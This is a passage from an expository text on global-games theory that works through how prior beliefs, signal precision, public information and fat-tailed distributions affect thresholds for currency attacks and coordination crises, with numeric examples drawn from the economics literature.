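The prior can also change which investors a government should subsidize. Szkup considers a government that wants enough investors to join a project and can subsidize groups with different costs. If signals are almost exact, the government should fully subsidize one group before moving to the next, ranking the groups by their influence on the project relative to what they gain from its success, regardless of their costs. With noisy signals and an informative prior, the first subsidies should go to investors with high costs if the prior is optimistic about the project,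 and to those with low costs if it is pessimistic. This is probably because optimistic investors with low costs would join anyway, while pessimistic investors with high costs would need a very large subsidy. The government may also do best by partly subsidizing several groups at once.

### Narrowing the prior

With the mean z fixed at 0.3, raising the precision α from 1 to 4 reduces the standard deviation of strengths in the group from 1 to 0.5 and raises the threshold from 0.522 to 0.629. When z is 0.7, the same change lowers the threshold from 0.478 to 0.371. A narrower prior makes agents more confident that the regime is weak or that it is strong, and more confident that others share this opinion.

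At a mean of 0.3, the chance of collapse rises from 0.588 to 0.745. The narrower distribution around 0.3 contains fewer strong regimes, which alone would have raised the chance to about 0.67 if the threshold had stayed at 0.522. At a mean of 0.7, the chance falls from 0.412 to 0.255.

Metz (2003), in *Private and Public Information in Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, worked out the direction of these effects for any cost. In Metz's model, a central bank publishes economic data that act as a public signal, and speculators also have private signals. In terms of the prior, a higher α raises the threshold if

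θ* > z + Φ⁻¹(c) / (2√(α + β)),

and lowers it if the inequality is reversed. At c = 0.5, the condition is simply that the prior mean lies below the threshold.

More precise private signals usually have the opposite effect. A higher β lowers the threshold if

θ* > z + Φ⁻¹(c) / √(α + β),

and raises it if the inequality is reversed. This condition is equivalent to x* > z, which makes it easier to interpret. If the marginal attacker's signal is above the prior mean, giving more weight to the signal makes the regime look stronger, so this agent no longer wants to attack and the threshold falls. If the signal is below the prior mean, more weight on it makes the regime look weaker and the threshold rises.

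The two conditions differ slightly unless c is one half. Suppose c is 0.3, with α = 4 and β = 16. If the prior mean is below 0.760, a more precise prior raises the threshold and more precise signals lower it. If the mean is above 0.798, both effects are reversed. Between these values, more precision of either kind lowers the threshold. When c is 0.7, there is a similar band, between means of 0.202 and 0.240, where more precision of either kind raises the threshold. (A footnote by Metz assigns these cases the other way round, but Metz's own formulas give this result.)

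Metz concludes that precise public information makes a crisis more likely when fundamentals are bad and less likely when they are good, while precise private information does the reverse. Earlier work with only private information had found that more precision always makes a crisis less likely. Strictly, Metz's result depends on whether the public signal is good or bad, not on the fundamentals themselves. The two usually agree, but a sound economy that publishes disappointing figures is in the "bad" case. A central bank also can't use the result by publishing more precise data when the news is good, because Metz assumes that the bank commits to a level of precision before it learns θ. If speculators knew that the bank published precise data only in good times, they would treat vague data as bad news.

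Metz measures the probability of a crisis by the size of θ*, admits in a footnote that this is not strictly correct, and expects a more realistic prior to give similar results. It usually does, but not when c is 0.3 and the mean is 0.74. Raising α from 1 to 4 then lifts the threshold from 0.702 to 0.712 but slightly lowers the chance of collapse, from 0.485 to 0.477. Because the mean is above the threshold, narrowing the distribution reduces the chance of collapse, in this case by more than the higher threshold increases it.

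### More accurate signals and the vanishing-noise limit

In the equation, the prior mean drops out as private signals become very accurate. As β grows with α fixed, α/√β and α/β approach zero, so θ* approaches 1 − c, as it does for any smooth prior. The table shows this convergence for two groups when c is 0.5 and α is 4.

| Standard deviation of signal errors | β | θ*, mean 0.3 | θ*, mean 0.7 | Chance of collapse, mean 0.3 | Chance of collapse, mean 0.7 |
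| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.629 | 0.371 | 0.745 | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.538 | 0.462 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 0.025 | 1,600 | 0.508 | 0.492 | 0.662 | 0.338 |
| Limit | ∞ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.655 | 0.345 |

When private readings are no more accurate than the prior, a peg's group almost determines whether it survives. A peg of strength 0.8 falls if it is in the weak group, and a peg of strength 0.2 survives if it is in the strong one. When the errors in private readings are 0.025, the group matters only for pegs with strength very close to 0.5. The peg of strength 0.6 from the weak group falls when errors are 0.25 but survives when they are 0.1.

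Even in the limit, weak groups collapse more often than strong ones, 65.5 percent against 34.5 percent, because more of their regimes lie below the common threshold. Only the strategic effect disappears. It shrinks roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the signal errors, so reducing it to a tenth requires about 100 times as much precision. Whether the limit is a good approximation for currency markets therefore depends on how accurately speculators can judge a government's resolve, which is much harder to observe than its reserves. Angeletos's lecture notes show that the threshold also approaches 1 − c if the accuracy of private signals stays fixed while public information becomes very vague.

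Szkup proves that the multiplier grows without bound as private signals become exact. But in the same limit agents stop paying attention to the prior, so a change in its mean has almost no direct effect to multiply. With signal errors of 0.025 and a mean of 0.5, the multiplier is about 18, but lowering the mean by 0.01 raises the threshold by only 0.0004 in total, compared with 0.0066 when errors are 0.25.

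The threshold doesn't always move steadily toward its limit as signals improve. Szkup (2014) shows in an earlier draft, *Information Structure and Comparative Statics in Simple Global Games*, that it can fall and then rise, or the reverse. Suppose c is 0.3, α is 4 and the prior mean is 0.79. As the signal precision β rises from 4 to about 20, the threshold falls from 0.738 to 0.684, and it then rises toward 0.700 as β increases further. When β is 4, the cutoff signal is about 1.06, far above the prior mean, so relying more on signals makes agents attack less. This lowers the cutoff, and once it drops below 0.79, relying more on signals makes them attack more. Such reversals happen only when c differs from one half and the prior mean lies in a limited range near 1 − c. In those cases, a government that tests the effect of a small improvement in information could be misled about the effect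 of a large one.

Szkup's draft also shows that these results depend on the shape of the distributions. If both the prior and the signal errors are uniform, as in the earlier elimination example, there is no pull toward the mean, and signal accuracy doesn't affect the threshold.

### When the payoff depends on the strength of the regime

So far, an attacker has earned 1 − c from a successful attack regardless of θ. Iachan and Nenov (2014), in *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games*, allow both the gain from a successful attack and the loss from a failed one to vary with θ. They first assume a flat prior, so agents have no prior mean to rely on. Noisier private signals then raise the threshold if the payoff from success is more sensitive to θ than the payoff from failure, and lower it if the payoff from failure is more sensitive. If neither payoff depends on θ, noise has no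 effect and the threshold is the familiar θ* = 1 − c.

Currency attacks are an example in which noise is harmful. A speculator gains more from a successful attack when the economy is weaker, but loses the same transaction cost whenever the peg holds. Suppose a successful attacker earns 1.5 − θ, where θ is the regime's strength, every attacker pays 0.5, and signals are spread evenly within a fixed distance of θ. With almost no noise, regimes up to a strength of 0.5 fall. The threshold rises to 0.516 when that distance is 0.1, and to 0.543 when it is 0.3. More noise makes both very weak and very strong regimes seem more possible. Attackers would gain more from a very weak regime, but would lose no more to a very strong regime than to a moderately strong one, so noise makes attacking more attractive.

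In a bank run, the asymmetry reverses. Depositors who stay in a surviving bank earn more if the bank is sounder, so they would give up more by running. If the bank fails, the advantage of having run does not depend on how unsound it was. Noise therefore makes waiting more attractive and lowers the threshold. When creditors decide whether to renew a loan, both payoffs vary with the borrower's strength, so the effect of noise depends on which varies more. Iachan and Nenov also find that small, normally distributed noise tends to do more harm to regimes that a smaller attack can bring down.

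They then add an informative prior and separate two effects of changing β, which alters both how accurately agents know θ overall and how much they rely on private rather than shared information. When private signals are much more precise than the prior, the effect of overall accuracy still depends on how payoffs vary with θ, while relying more on private signals raises the threshold if the prior mean is high and lowers it if the mean is low. Whether transparency stabilizes or destabilizes markets therefore depends on the payoffs, the prior mean and the kind of information. These predictions may also fail to describe real behavior. In *Information quality and regime change* (Helland, Iachan and colleagues, 2021), laboratory subjects became more cautious when information was noisier, in a game where the theory predicts more attacks.

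All these models assume that agents know how precise their information is. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) shows that when the quality of news is itself unclear, players move toward whichever action has a constant payoff, an effect that merely imprecise news doesn't have. In a currency attack, that action is to abstain, so doubts about the quality of news should calm speculators. For a creditor, it is to refuse to renew the loan, so the same doubts can set off a debt crisis.

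### When some agents know more than others

Currency markets include both large banks with research departments and small investors who rely on the news. *EX-Ante Information Heterogeneity in Global Games Models with Application to Team Production* (Kim, Shim and Song, 2025) divides agents into experts, who have more precise private signals, and non-experts. Everyone sees the same public signal, which serves as the prior mean.

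They prove that non-experts are more aggressive than experts if the attack cost c is below one half and the public signal is below the threshold. Non-experts give more weight to the public signal, which in this case makes the regime look weak. Experts are more aggressive if c is above one half and the public signal is above the threshold. The theorem doesn't cover cases in which c is below one half and the signal is above the threshold, or c is above one half and the signal is below it.

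The running example, with a cost of one half, shows the same pattern. Suppose the mean is 0.3 and half of the speculators become experts, which reduces the standard deviation of those speculators' errors from 0.25 to 0.125. The threshold falls from 0.629 to 0.584. Non-experts attack if their signal is below 0.655, but experts attack only if theirs is below 0.602. If everyone were an expert, the threshold would be 0.550. In a weak group, then, each additional expert makes the regimes somewhat safer, and non-experts also attack less because they know that fewer of the experts will join them.

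Kim and colleagues apply this to a manager whose workers each decide whether to put effort into a joint project, which succeeds if enough of them do. The "attack" here is putting in effort, which the manager wants. If effort is a small burden and the public signal suggests that the project is easy, the manager should give workers no additional private information, because that would only weaken their shared optimism. If effort is a heavy burden and the project looks hard, the manager should tell everyone as much as possible. They also suggest that the 2021 rally in GameStop shares, led by small investors, was an attack by non-experts. They don't test this, and their theorem would apply only if joining the rally was cheap and public information made its target look weak.

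## When a precise prior brings back several equilibria

In every example so far, the threshold equation has had exactly one solution. With a narrow enough prior, it can have three, and the same regime can then either fall or survive in the theory, as under common knowledge.

### The uniqueness condition

The equation for a normal prior and normal signal errors was

θ* = Φ( (α/√β)(θ* − z) − √(1 + α/β)·Φ⁻¹(c) ).

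Imagine plotting each side against θ*. The left side is a straight line with slope 1. The right side is an S-shaped curve that lies above 0 at θ* = 0 and below 1 at θ* = 1, so the two cross at least once. They can cross more than once only if the curve is steeper than the line somewhere. The slope of Φ at any point is the height of the bell curve there, which is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Multiplying by the coefficient α/√β gives the steepest possible slope of the right side:

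α/√(2πβ).

If this is at most 1, meaning β ≥ α²/(2π), there is only one threshold, whatever the prior mean and the cost. Angeletos proves that in that case there are also no other kinds of equilibria.

The standard deviation of the errors in private signals must be no larger than about 2.5 times the variance of the prior. If strengths within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 0.63. At 0.25 the limit is 0.16, and at 0.1 it is 0.025. Halving the group's standard deviation therefore cuts the limit to a quarter.

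The exact condition depends on the payoffs. In *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, Morris and Shin (2001) derive a similar condition for a bank run in which each extra withdrawal slightly reduces what the remaining depositors earn. With a prior precision of 16, their condition requires a signal precision of about 25. The attack game requires 41, because an attacker's payoff jumps when the regime falls.

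### Three thresholds

Suppose that c is 0.5 and that α and β are both 16, so that strengths and signal errors each have a standard deviation of 0.25. Uniqueness would require β to be at least 40.7. The equation becomes θ* = Φ(4(θ* − z)), with these solutions:

| Prior mean z | Regime thresholds θ* |
| --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.997 |
| 0.40 | 0.991 |
| 0.45 | 0.059, 0.361 and 0.984 |
| 0.50 | 0.030, 0.500 and 0.970 |
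| 0.55 | 0.016, 0.639 and 0.941 |
| 0.60 | 0.009 |
| 0.70 | 0.003 |

If speculators expect few others to attack when the mean is 0.5, they attack only at signals below −0.44, and 3 percent of the group's regimes collapse. If they expect many others to attack, they attack at any signal below 1.44, and 97 percent collapse. Almost no speculators attack a regime of strength 0.5 in the first equilibrium, and almost all do in the second.

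The equilibrium with a threshold of 0.5 is unstable. In the earlier example, each round of Szkup's multiplier added 77 percent as much as the one before, so the total was finite. Here each round adds about 123 percent as much. If speculators became slightly more aggressive than the equilibrium requires, each round would make them more aggressive still, until they reached the equilibrium with the highest threshold.

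When the mean is 0.3, the only threshold is 0.997, and nearly every regime in the group falls. Several equilibria therefore require a prior that is narrow and centered in an ambiguous zone, which in this example runs from 0.41 to 0.59. Outside that zone, a narrow prior makes the outcome more predictable than a wide one does. The zone moves up as attacks get cheaper. It runs from 0.59 to 0.78 at c = 0.3, and from 0.79 to 0.97 at c = 0.14, the cost of a one-day attack at the Riksbank's 500 percent rate. When attacks are cheap, the outcome is therefore unclear for groups of fairly strong pegs.

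Morris and Shin (2005), in *Endogenous Public Signals and Coordination*, write that there is a unique equilibrium "if and only if" the condition on precisions holds. This is right if they mean uniqueness at every prior mean. At a particular mean, there may be only one equilibrium even when the condition fails, as the table shows.

### Why a narrow prior helps speculators coordinate

A high signal normally makes attacking less attractive, since the regime is probably strong. But if everyone moves to a higher cutoff, the marginal attacker has a higher signal and also expects more of the others to attack. When signals are much more precise than the prior, the bad news about the regime outweighs the good news about the others. With α = 4 and β = 16, raising everyone's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the marginal attacker's chance of success from 50 to 43 percent. With α and β both at 16, the same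 change raises it from 50 to 55 percent, because the marginal attacker relies less on the signal and revises the estimate of θ less. A higher cutoff can then be optimal for each player because the others use it too.

Agents also use the shared prior to predict what others think. Morris and Shin calculate the weights that the average estimate of θ puts on the true value and on the prior mean. With α = 4 and β = 16, the true value gets a weight of 0.8. In the average estimate of the average estimate, it gets 0.8², or 0.64, and by the fifth layer it gets 0.33. With equal precisions, the weight falls from 0.5 in the first layer to 0.03 in the fifth. As agents reason through more layers, their estimates soon approach the prior mean, which everyone knows. This comes close to common knowledge of θ, although nobody has observed θ exactly.

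These weights alone don't determine the number of thresholds, since α = β = 4 gives the same weights but only one threshold. How widely the group is spread relative to the critical range also matters. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 32 percent of regimes are either so weak that they fall without an attack or so strong that no attack can topple them. With a standard deviation of 0.25, fewer than 5 percent are.

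The elimination of dominated strategies starts from those extreme regimes, and with a narrow prior it stalls. An agent who thinks θ is probably below 0 attacks whatever the others do. With the prior mean at 0.5 and both precisions at 16, an agent's estimate of θ is halfway between the signal and 0.5, so agents with signals below −0.5 attack. These few agents bring down regimes with θ up to 0.019. Knowing this, agents with signals up to −0.46 attack, which brings down regimes up to 0.026. The process stops at a signal cutoff of −0.44 and a regime threshold of 0.03. Elimination from the top stops at a cutoff of 1.44 and a threshold of 0.97. For signals between the two cutoffs, rationality alone doesn't rule out either action. Angeletos leaves open whether there are also equilibria without a simple cutoff rule.

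### When public and private noise both vanish

Morris and Shin (1998) obtained their result by holding the prior fixed while private errors shrank to zero. *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig, 2002) lets both kinds of information become more precise at once. The common-knowledge equilibria return in the limit if the variance of the public signal shrinks faster than the standard deviation of private signals, which means that α/√β in the threshold equation grows without bound.

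Public information can satisfy this condition while being much less accurate than private information. If private errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, several equilibria exist for some prior means once the standard deviation of public errors is below 0.063. If private errors shrink a hundredfold, to 0.0001, the limit for public errors falls only tenfold, to 0.0063. A public signal can then bring back several equilibria even though its errors are about 63 times as large as private errors.

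Hellwig links this to common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge. An event is common p-belief if everyone assigns it probability at least p, everyone assigns probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. The same condition on rates determines whether common p-belief approaches common knowledge as the noise disappears.

A lending example from Morris and Shin (2001) is a borderline case. In each period, lenders choose whether to keep funding a project. They all know its strength in the previous period, and each gets a private signal of its current strength. When periods have length Δ, the change in strength has variance Δ and the private errors have variance Δ². This makes α/√β equal to 1 however short the periods are, so there is always one threshold, but the public information never stops mattering. As the project weakens, its collapse point rises. Near that point, the chance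 of collapse grows about 1.66 times as fast as it would with a fixed collapse point. The condition for a single threshold would fail if the change in strength had a variance below about 0.4Δ per period, with the same private errors.

The 1998 theorem still holds, but Hellwig changes what economists can conclude from it. In a working paper of almost the same name, Hellwig (2000) had already written that Morris and Shin's critique of multiple equilibria "is not robust", since multiple equilibria persist in the limit if some valuable public information exists. The 2002 condition is more exact because it distinguishes the ways of approaching common knowledge that lead to one equilibrium from those that lead to several. Morris and Shin wrote in 2001 that the freedom of beliefs to float over the fundamentals was "largely illusory" under realistic information. By 2005 they were summarizing the theory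 as predicting a unique equilibrium when there is not "too much public information", and they acknowledged that this condition is hard to relate to real situations.

### Sunspots

Economists use the word *sunspot* for a random event that people can observe but that has no effect on payoffs. In Obstfeld's 1984 model, a sunspot determines whether a run happens. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, show that sunspots can no longer trigger attacks when speculators have private signals and the threshold is unique. Because sunspots don't affect payoffs, agents can eliminate the same dominated actions whichever sunspot they observe, and they always reach the same cutoff. Only an agent whose signal exactly equals the cutoff could base the decision on the sunspot. The proof doesn't assume that agents know each other's strategies, and it covers many distributions besides the normal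 and uniform ones.

If there are several thresholds, a sunspot can determine which one speculators use. With α and β at 16 and a mean of 0.5, speculators could flip a coin and use the cutoff −0.44 on heads and 1.44 on tails. A peg of strength 0.6 would then survive on heads and fall on tails. In the group with a mean of 0.3, the coin would be irrelevant. Speculators could also fail to coordinate, because rationality allows any action between the two cutoffs. Some could expect the caution that follows heads while others attack.

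Heinemann and Moradi (2018), in *Sunspots in Global Games*, relax the assumption that everyone expects others to be rational. Each agent in their model believes that a certain share of the others will blindly follow a sunspot message. For intermediate signals, these followers could decide the outcome, so a rational agent follows the message too, even if the precision condition holds and no blind followers exist. In their laboratory experiment, about a third of the groups eventually followed sunspots.

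Another weakness of sunspots as an explanation is that, if everyone sees the sunspot, theory doesn't determine how often it causes an attack. Mitkov (2025), in *Private sunspots in games of coordinated attack*, offers a solution for games with an active defender and no uncertainty about fundamentals. The defender chooses how much to spend on defense but can't commit to an amount or show it to the attackers, and spends more if an attack is more likely.

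In a simple case with two attackers, each gives up c to attack and wins a prize only if both attack. The prize shrinks as the defense improves. Suppose c is 0.2 and the defender's best response to an attack probability of q leaves a prize of 1 − q. If both attackers see the same sunspot, each knows what the other will do, and attacking is worthwhile if the prize is at least 0.2, so any attack probability up to 0.8 is possible. Now suppose each sees the sunspot with a tiny error of their own. An attacker at the cutoff thinks the other is equally likely to attack or not, so half the prize must equal 0.2. The prize is then 0.4, and the attack probability is 0.6. If c rises to 0.3, the probability falls to 0.4.

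The marginal attacker's uniform beliefs thus play the same role as in a global game, but they select a probability instead of a threshold. A small change in the economy changes this probability slightly, while in a global game with almost no noise the same change can turn certain survival into certain collapse. Mitkov applies the method to a bank that can't commit to freezing withdrawals. When depositors are more risk-averse, the bank makes larger early payments, which leave it weaker once a run starts and make runs more likely.

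The method works only if the defender reacts to the threat. It describes only equilibria in which sunspots matter, without explaining why they matter, and an equilibrium without attacks may also exist. Mitkov also shows that the answer depends on the errors. If both attackers see exactly the same sunspot half of the time, the attack probability in the example rises from 0.60 to 0.73.

### Does transparency stabilize a regime?

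In 1998 Morris and Shin argued that public announcements calm markets by restoring common knowledge. Heinemann and Illing say this interpretation may be misleading. If private information is very accurate, regimes above the unique threshold are safe, and common knowledge would again expose those in the critical range to attack.

Heinemann and Illing prefer a different kind of transparency, in which the government makes each speculator's private information more accurate. They prove that this lowers the threshold when errors are uniform and currency payoffs are like those in Iachan and Nenov's example. They therefore suggest giving reliable information to anyone who asks, without announcing it publicly. They caution, however, that the result can change with normal distributions, that governments may be tempted to distort information, and that preventing the collapse of an unsustainable peg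 may not be good for the country.

Suppose that in the normal model c is 0.5, the prior mean is 0.5, α is 4 and β is 16, so that the threshold is 0.5 and a peg of strength 0.6 survives. The central bank then publishes a report with a precision of 12, which raises the precision of shared information to 16. There is a 22 percent chance that the report puts the shared mean below 0.41, in which case the peg falls, and a 47 percent chance that it puts the mean above 0.59, in which case the peg survives. In the remaining 31 percent of cases, the peg may either fall or survive. A peg of strength 0.4, which would have fallen without the report, is certain to survive 22 percent of the time and certain to fall 47 percent of the time. If speculators instead received the same amount of information privately, with independent errors, the threshold would stay at 0.5, so the stronger peg would still survive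 and the weaker one would still fall.

A government would find it hard to give out information with independent errors, as the model assumes, because everyone who asks for the same document reads the same mistakes. Morris and Shin (2005) study signals whose errors are partly shared. Publishing the average of everyone's estimates would reveal θ in the standard model, but not when agents have two private signals that each contain a shared error, even if every agent's own information were nearly perfect. Morris and Shin could not solve the attack game with these signals, so they don't know whether it has only one equilibrium.

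Angeletos and Werning (2004), in *Crises and Prices*, raise a further problem for the advice to improve private information. Better private information can itself bring back several equilibria, because traders act on it and prices then reveal some of it to everyone. If the public signal were fixed, more accurate private signals would make other agents harder to predict and eventually remove the influence of sunspots.

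## How the shape of the distribution matters

Two groups of regimes with the same typical strength can face different attacks if extreme strengths are more common in one group. Extreme strengths are very rare in a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about one regime in 44 lies more than 1 below the mean, but only one in 3.5 million lies more than 2.5 below it. An agent who sees an extremely low signal will therefore suspect that it is inaccurate and expect others to have seen signals closer to the mean.

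### Computing the rank belief

An agent's rank belief is the probability it assigns to another agent having a lower signal. This probability is one half at every signal under a flat prior, but it varies with the signal under a normal prior.

As before, an agent with signal x estimates θ at (αz + βx)/(α + β), with variance 1/(α + β). Another agent's signal equals θ plus an independent error with variance 1/β, so the agent expects it to have the same mean and a variance of

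1/(α + β) + 1/β = (α + 2β) / (β(α + β)).

The agent's own signal differs from that mean by (α/(α + β))(x − z). Dividing this gap by the standard deviation gives the rank belief:

R(x) = Φ( (α/(α + β))(x − z) / √((α + 2β)/(β(α + β))) ).

Suppose α and β are both 1 and z is 0. An agent who sees a signal of −3 estimates θ at −1.5 and has a rank belief of about 0.11, which means the agent expects about 89 percent of the others to have seen a higher signal. Agents with more extreme signals are more certain that they are outliers.

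### Fat tails

A distribution has fat tails if its density falls only as a power of the distance from the center. The Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + θ²)), is one example. Far from the center, doubling the distance cuts this density to about a quarter. About 3 percent of Cauchy values lie below −10, while a standard normal distribution almost never produces such a value.

The table compares rank beliefs under the two priors. Both are centered on 0, and signal errors are normal with variance 1.

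| Signal x | Rank belief, normal prior | Rank belief, fat-tailed prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| −2 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| −3 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| −10 | 0.00002 | 0.44 |

An agent with a normal prior who sees −10 can attribute it to an extreme θ or an extreme error, both very unlikely. The most likely combination is an equal share of each, so the agent estimates θ at −5. With the fat-tailed prior, a θ near −10 is unusual, but an error of five standard deviations is almost impossible. The agent therefore estimates θ at −9.8 and concludes that nearly everyone has seen a similar signal. Other agents' signals are then almost as likely to be lower than the agent's own as higher, and the rank belief returns toward one half.

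This changes which regimes fall. As in the earlier examples, c = 0.5 and signal errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. Strengths in one set of groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, while those in the other follow a Cauchy distribution scaled so that half of them lie within 0.5 of the center.

| Center of the group | Regime threshold θ*, normal | Regime threshold θ*, fat-tailed |
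| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.43 |
| 6 | practically 0 | 0.46 |

A peg's strength can drop to 0.4 even if it comes from a distribution centered on 3. If the distribution is normal, the peg survives because each speculator with a low reading distrusts that reading and expects the others to have higher ones. If the distribution has fat tails, speculators believe their low readings and the peg falls. With fat tails, a better reputation, meaning a higher center, eventually gives less protection to a regime that has fallen far below it. As the center rises further, the threshold below which regimes fall returns to 1 − c, its value under a flat prior.

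### Large shocks

Morris and Yildiz use this property of fat tails to explain when a population switches from one equilibrium to another. Their model is the crowd version of the investment game, in which investing earns a return r plus the share of others who invest, minus 1. Investing is risk dominant when r is above ½. Staying out corresponds to attacking, though no regime falls in this game.

Each player knows their own return but not what produced it. The return is

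r = y + σ(η + ε),

where y is the return everyone expected, η is a shock common to all players, ε is an individual shock, and σ sets the size of both. The common shock has fat tails and the individual shocks have thinner ones. Coordination matters a lot when σ is small, since players then have nearly equal returns.

Suppose players invest when their return r is above some cutoff. A player at the cutoff expects a share R of the others (the rank belief) to have lower returns and stay out, so investing earns r − R. This player must be indifferent, so the cutoff return equals R. With fat tails, R rises from ½ as the shock grows, reaches a maximum, and falls back to ½. In Morris and Yildiz's main example, where η has a fat-tailed t-distribution and ε is normal, the maximum is about 0.738. A player with a return above 0.738 therefore invests in any equilibrium, and one with a return below 0.262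 stays out, whatever the size of the shock. Under common knowledge, a return would have to rise above 1 or fall below 0 to force a switch.

Between these levels, the outcome can depend on how large the shock was. A simpler example from the same paper shows why. Individual shocks are spread evenly between −½ and ½. With probability 0.6 there is no common shock, and otherwise the common shock is equally likely to take any value. Suppose σ is 0.1, so individual returns differ from the average by at most 0.05, and the average return is 0.4.

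- If players expected 0.6, all of them have returns at least 0.15 below expectations. Individual luck can't explain this, so they know there was a common shock, but they can't tell whether they did better or worse than others. Everyone's rank belief is ½, so by the earlier argument from rank beliefs only the risk-dominant action, staying out, can be justified. Nobody invests.
- If players expected 0.42, a player with a return of 0.4 may have had slightly bad luck. This player's rank belief is 0.38, so investing is worthwhile if everyone with a higher return invests. All players with returns above 0.37, who are 80 percent of the total, can go on investing. They could also all stop.

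For the same average return, a crisis must therefore occur after a large drop but is only possible after a small one. A large drop makes a crisis inevitable only if it also takes returns below ½. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is large, but it doesn't force anyone to stop investing, because investing is still risk dominant.

A shock counts as large only in relation to σ. When players expect returns to barely move, even a small surprise counts as large.

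### The game over time

In the dynamic version, players repeat this game with a new common shock in each period, and they know last period's average return when they choose. Morris and Yildiz assume hysteresis, meaning that the majority keeps doing what it did before until that is no longer rationalizable. In one simulation, with σ = 0.01, the average return falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Nearly everyone keeps investing if it falls gradually, but if it falls in one step, investment drops to almost nothing and stays there.

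Switches after large shocks don't depend on hysteresis. In a 2016 working paper, Morris and Yildiz let the average return follow a random walk and prove that a large enough negative shock stops majority investment in every equilibrium if it leaves returns below ½. Hysteresis is needed only to rule out switches that happen for no reason.

The model's prediction falls between two older ones. If returns were common knowledge and players were equally reluctant to change, they would switch only when returns passed 0 or 1. If private noise were almost zero, they would switch every time returns crossed ½, which Morris and Yildiz think is not how real economies behave. Based on their own model, they advise letting an overheated economy cool slowly and giving a recovering one a large push once its fundamentals have improved.

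### Why thin tails give a different result

The result depends on how much of a large shock players attribute to their own luck. If the common and individual shocks are both normal, players attribute a fixed fraction to luck, so a player with a very low return thinks that nearly everyone else did better. The rank belief then approaches 0 or 1 as shocks grow. When σ is small, a player with a return between 0 and 1 can almost always justify either action, and a sharper fall to a given return makes players more willing to keep investing. If the common shock instead has a double exponential distribution, whose tails are thicker than the normal's but not fat, players attribute a roughly constant amount of a large shock to luck, and the rank belief levels off near 0.75. Very high or low returns can then force a switch before they reach 1 or 0, but the size of the shock has no separate effect. The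 part attributed to luck shrinks toward zero only with fat tails.

As evidence that fat tails are realistic, Morris and Yildiz cite a long empirical literature that finds them in changes in output, prices, asset returns and exchange rates. Fat tails also arise when people don't know how volatile the world is. A normal shock with an unknown variance can have a fat-tailed t-distribution, because a player who sees a very large shock concludes that the variance must be larger than expected.

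The assumption about individual shocks is harder to defend. Morris and Yildiz report that changes in gross domestic product have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, compared with 0.45 for the productivity shocks of individual firms. If individual shocks are read as productivity shocks, their mechanism would operate only after enormous aggregate shocks. They respond that individual shocks can also represent errors in observing the economy, which may be much smaller. This interpretation fits currency traders better than firms deciding whether to build a factory.

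### Draghi's speech

On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised "to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro". Investors had been demanding high interest rates on the debt of several eurozone governments, which worsened those governments' finances and so helped to justify the high rates. The rates fell after the speech, although many earlier announcements had failed to lower them.

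The usual explanation, that a public promise creates common knowledge, has the same weakness here as it had for the Mexican rescue. Morris and Yildiz suggest that the speech instead reduced common knowledge. It barely changed the fundamentals, but it was a large surprise, so traders inclined to bet against the debt no longer knew whether others were more optimistic than they were. In their account, the good equilibrium was already risk dominant, and this uncertainty was enough to make traders move to it.

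Unlike the common-knowledge account, this explains why the switch had to happen once the shock arrived. But the speech fits the model awkwardly, because players in the model never observe the common shock, whereas everyone heard Draghi. The private part would have to be each trader's view of what the promise was worth. Morris and Yildiz have no data on traders' beliefs, so the example illustrates their theory without testing it.

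### When agents disagree about the prior

All these agents share one prior. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, keeps the attack game and its payoffs but gives each agent a prior mean of their own. The means are normally distributed across the population with standard deviation s, and everybody knows this. Agents are aware that others disagree and still keep their own views, as analysts do who publish different exchange-rate forecasts. There is only one equilibrium, whatever the average prior mean and the cost, if

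β/α² + s² ≥ 1/(2π).

Without disagreement (s = 0), this condition reduces to the uniqueness condition for a common prior. When α and β are both 16 and the mean is 0.5, a common prior gives three equilibrium thresholds, but open disagreement with a standard deviation s of 0.31 or more leaves only one. If s is above about 0.4, there is a single equilibrium however precise the prior and the signals are.

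Disagreement has this effect because it leaves fewer moderates. Committed pessimists attack and committed optimists abstain whatever they expect others to do, so only the agents in between can switch together. Noisier private signals also spread opinions out, but in Kuhle's model they make multiple equilibria more likely, because agents then rely more on their priors and become easier to predict.

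As private signals become exact, players' prior beliefs about θ stop mattering, whether or not they share them, but disagreement about the errors in each other's signals can still matter. *Investor Sentiments* (Izmalkov and Yildiz, 2008) studies this in the two-investor game described earlier. It uses q for the probability each player assigns to the other having the more optimistic signal. With a common prior and symmetric players, q is ½, but without a common prior it can be anything between 0 and 1. Players invest if the return r plus q is above 1, so if q is 0.8, they invest at any return above 0.2, even when their signals are almost exact.

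A high q doesn't require either player to think that the other's signal is higher than their own on average. Suppose each player thinks that the other's signal exceeds their own by a tiny amount with probability 0.9, and falls short by nine times as much with probability 0.1. The average difference is zero, but q is 0.9. Only the probability that the other player is more optimistic matters, not the size of the difference.

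Their regime-change version works in a similar way. Let q(p) be the probability an agent assigns to at least a share 1 − p of the others being more inclined to attack. As the noise vanishes, the threshold satisfies

q(1 − θ*) = c.

A common prior gives q(p) = p, and so θ* = 1 − c. Now suppose that errors are normal, and that every speculator thinks the others' signals make the regime look weaker than it is by b standard deviations of the noise. The threshold becomes

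θ* = Φ(b − Φ⁻¹(c)).

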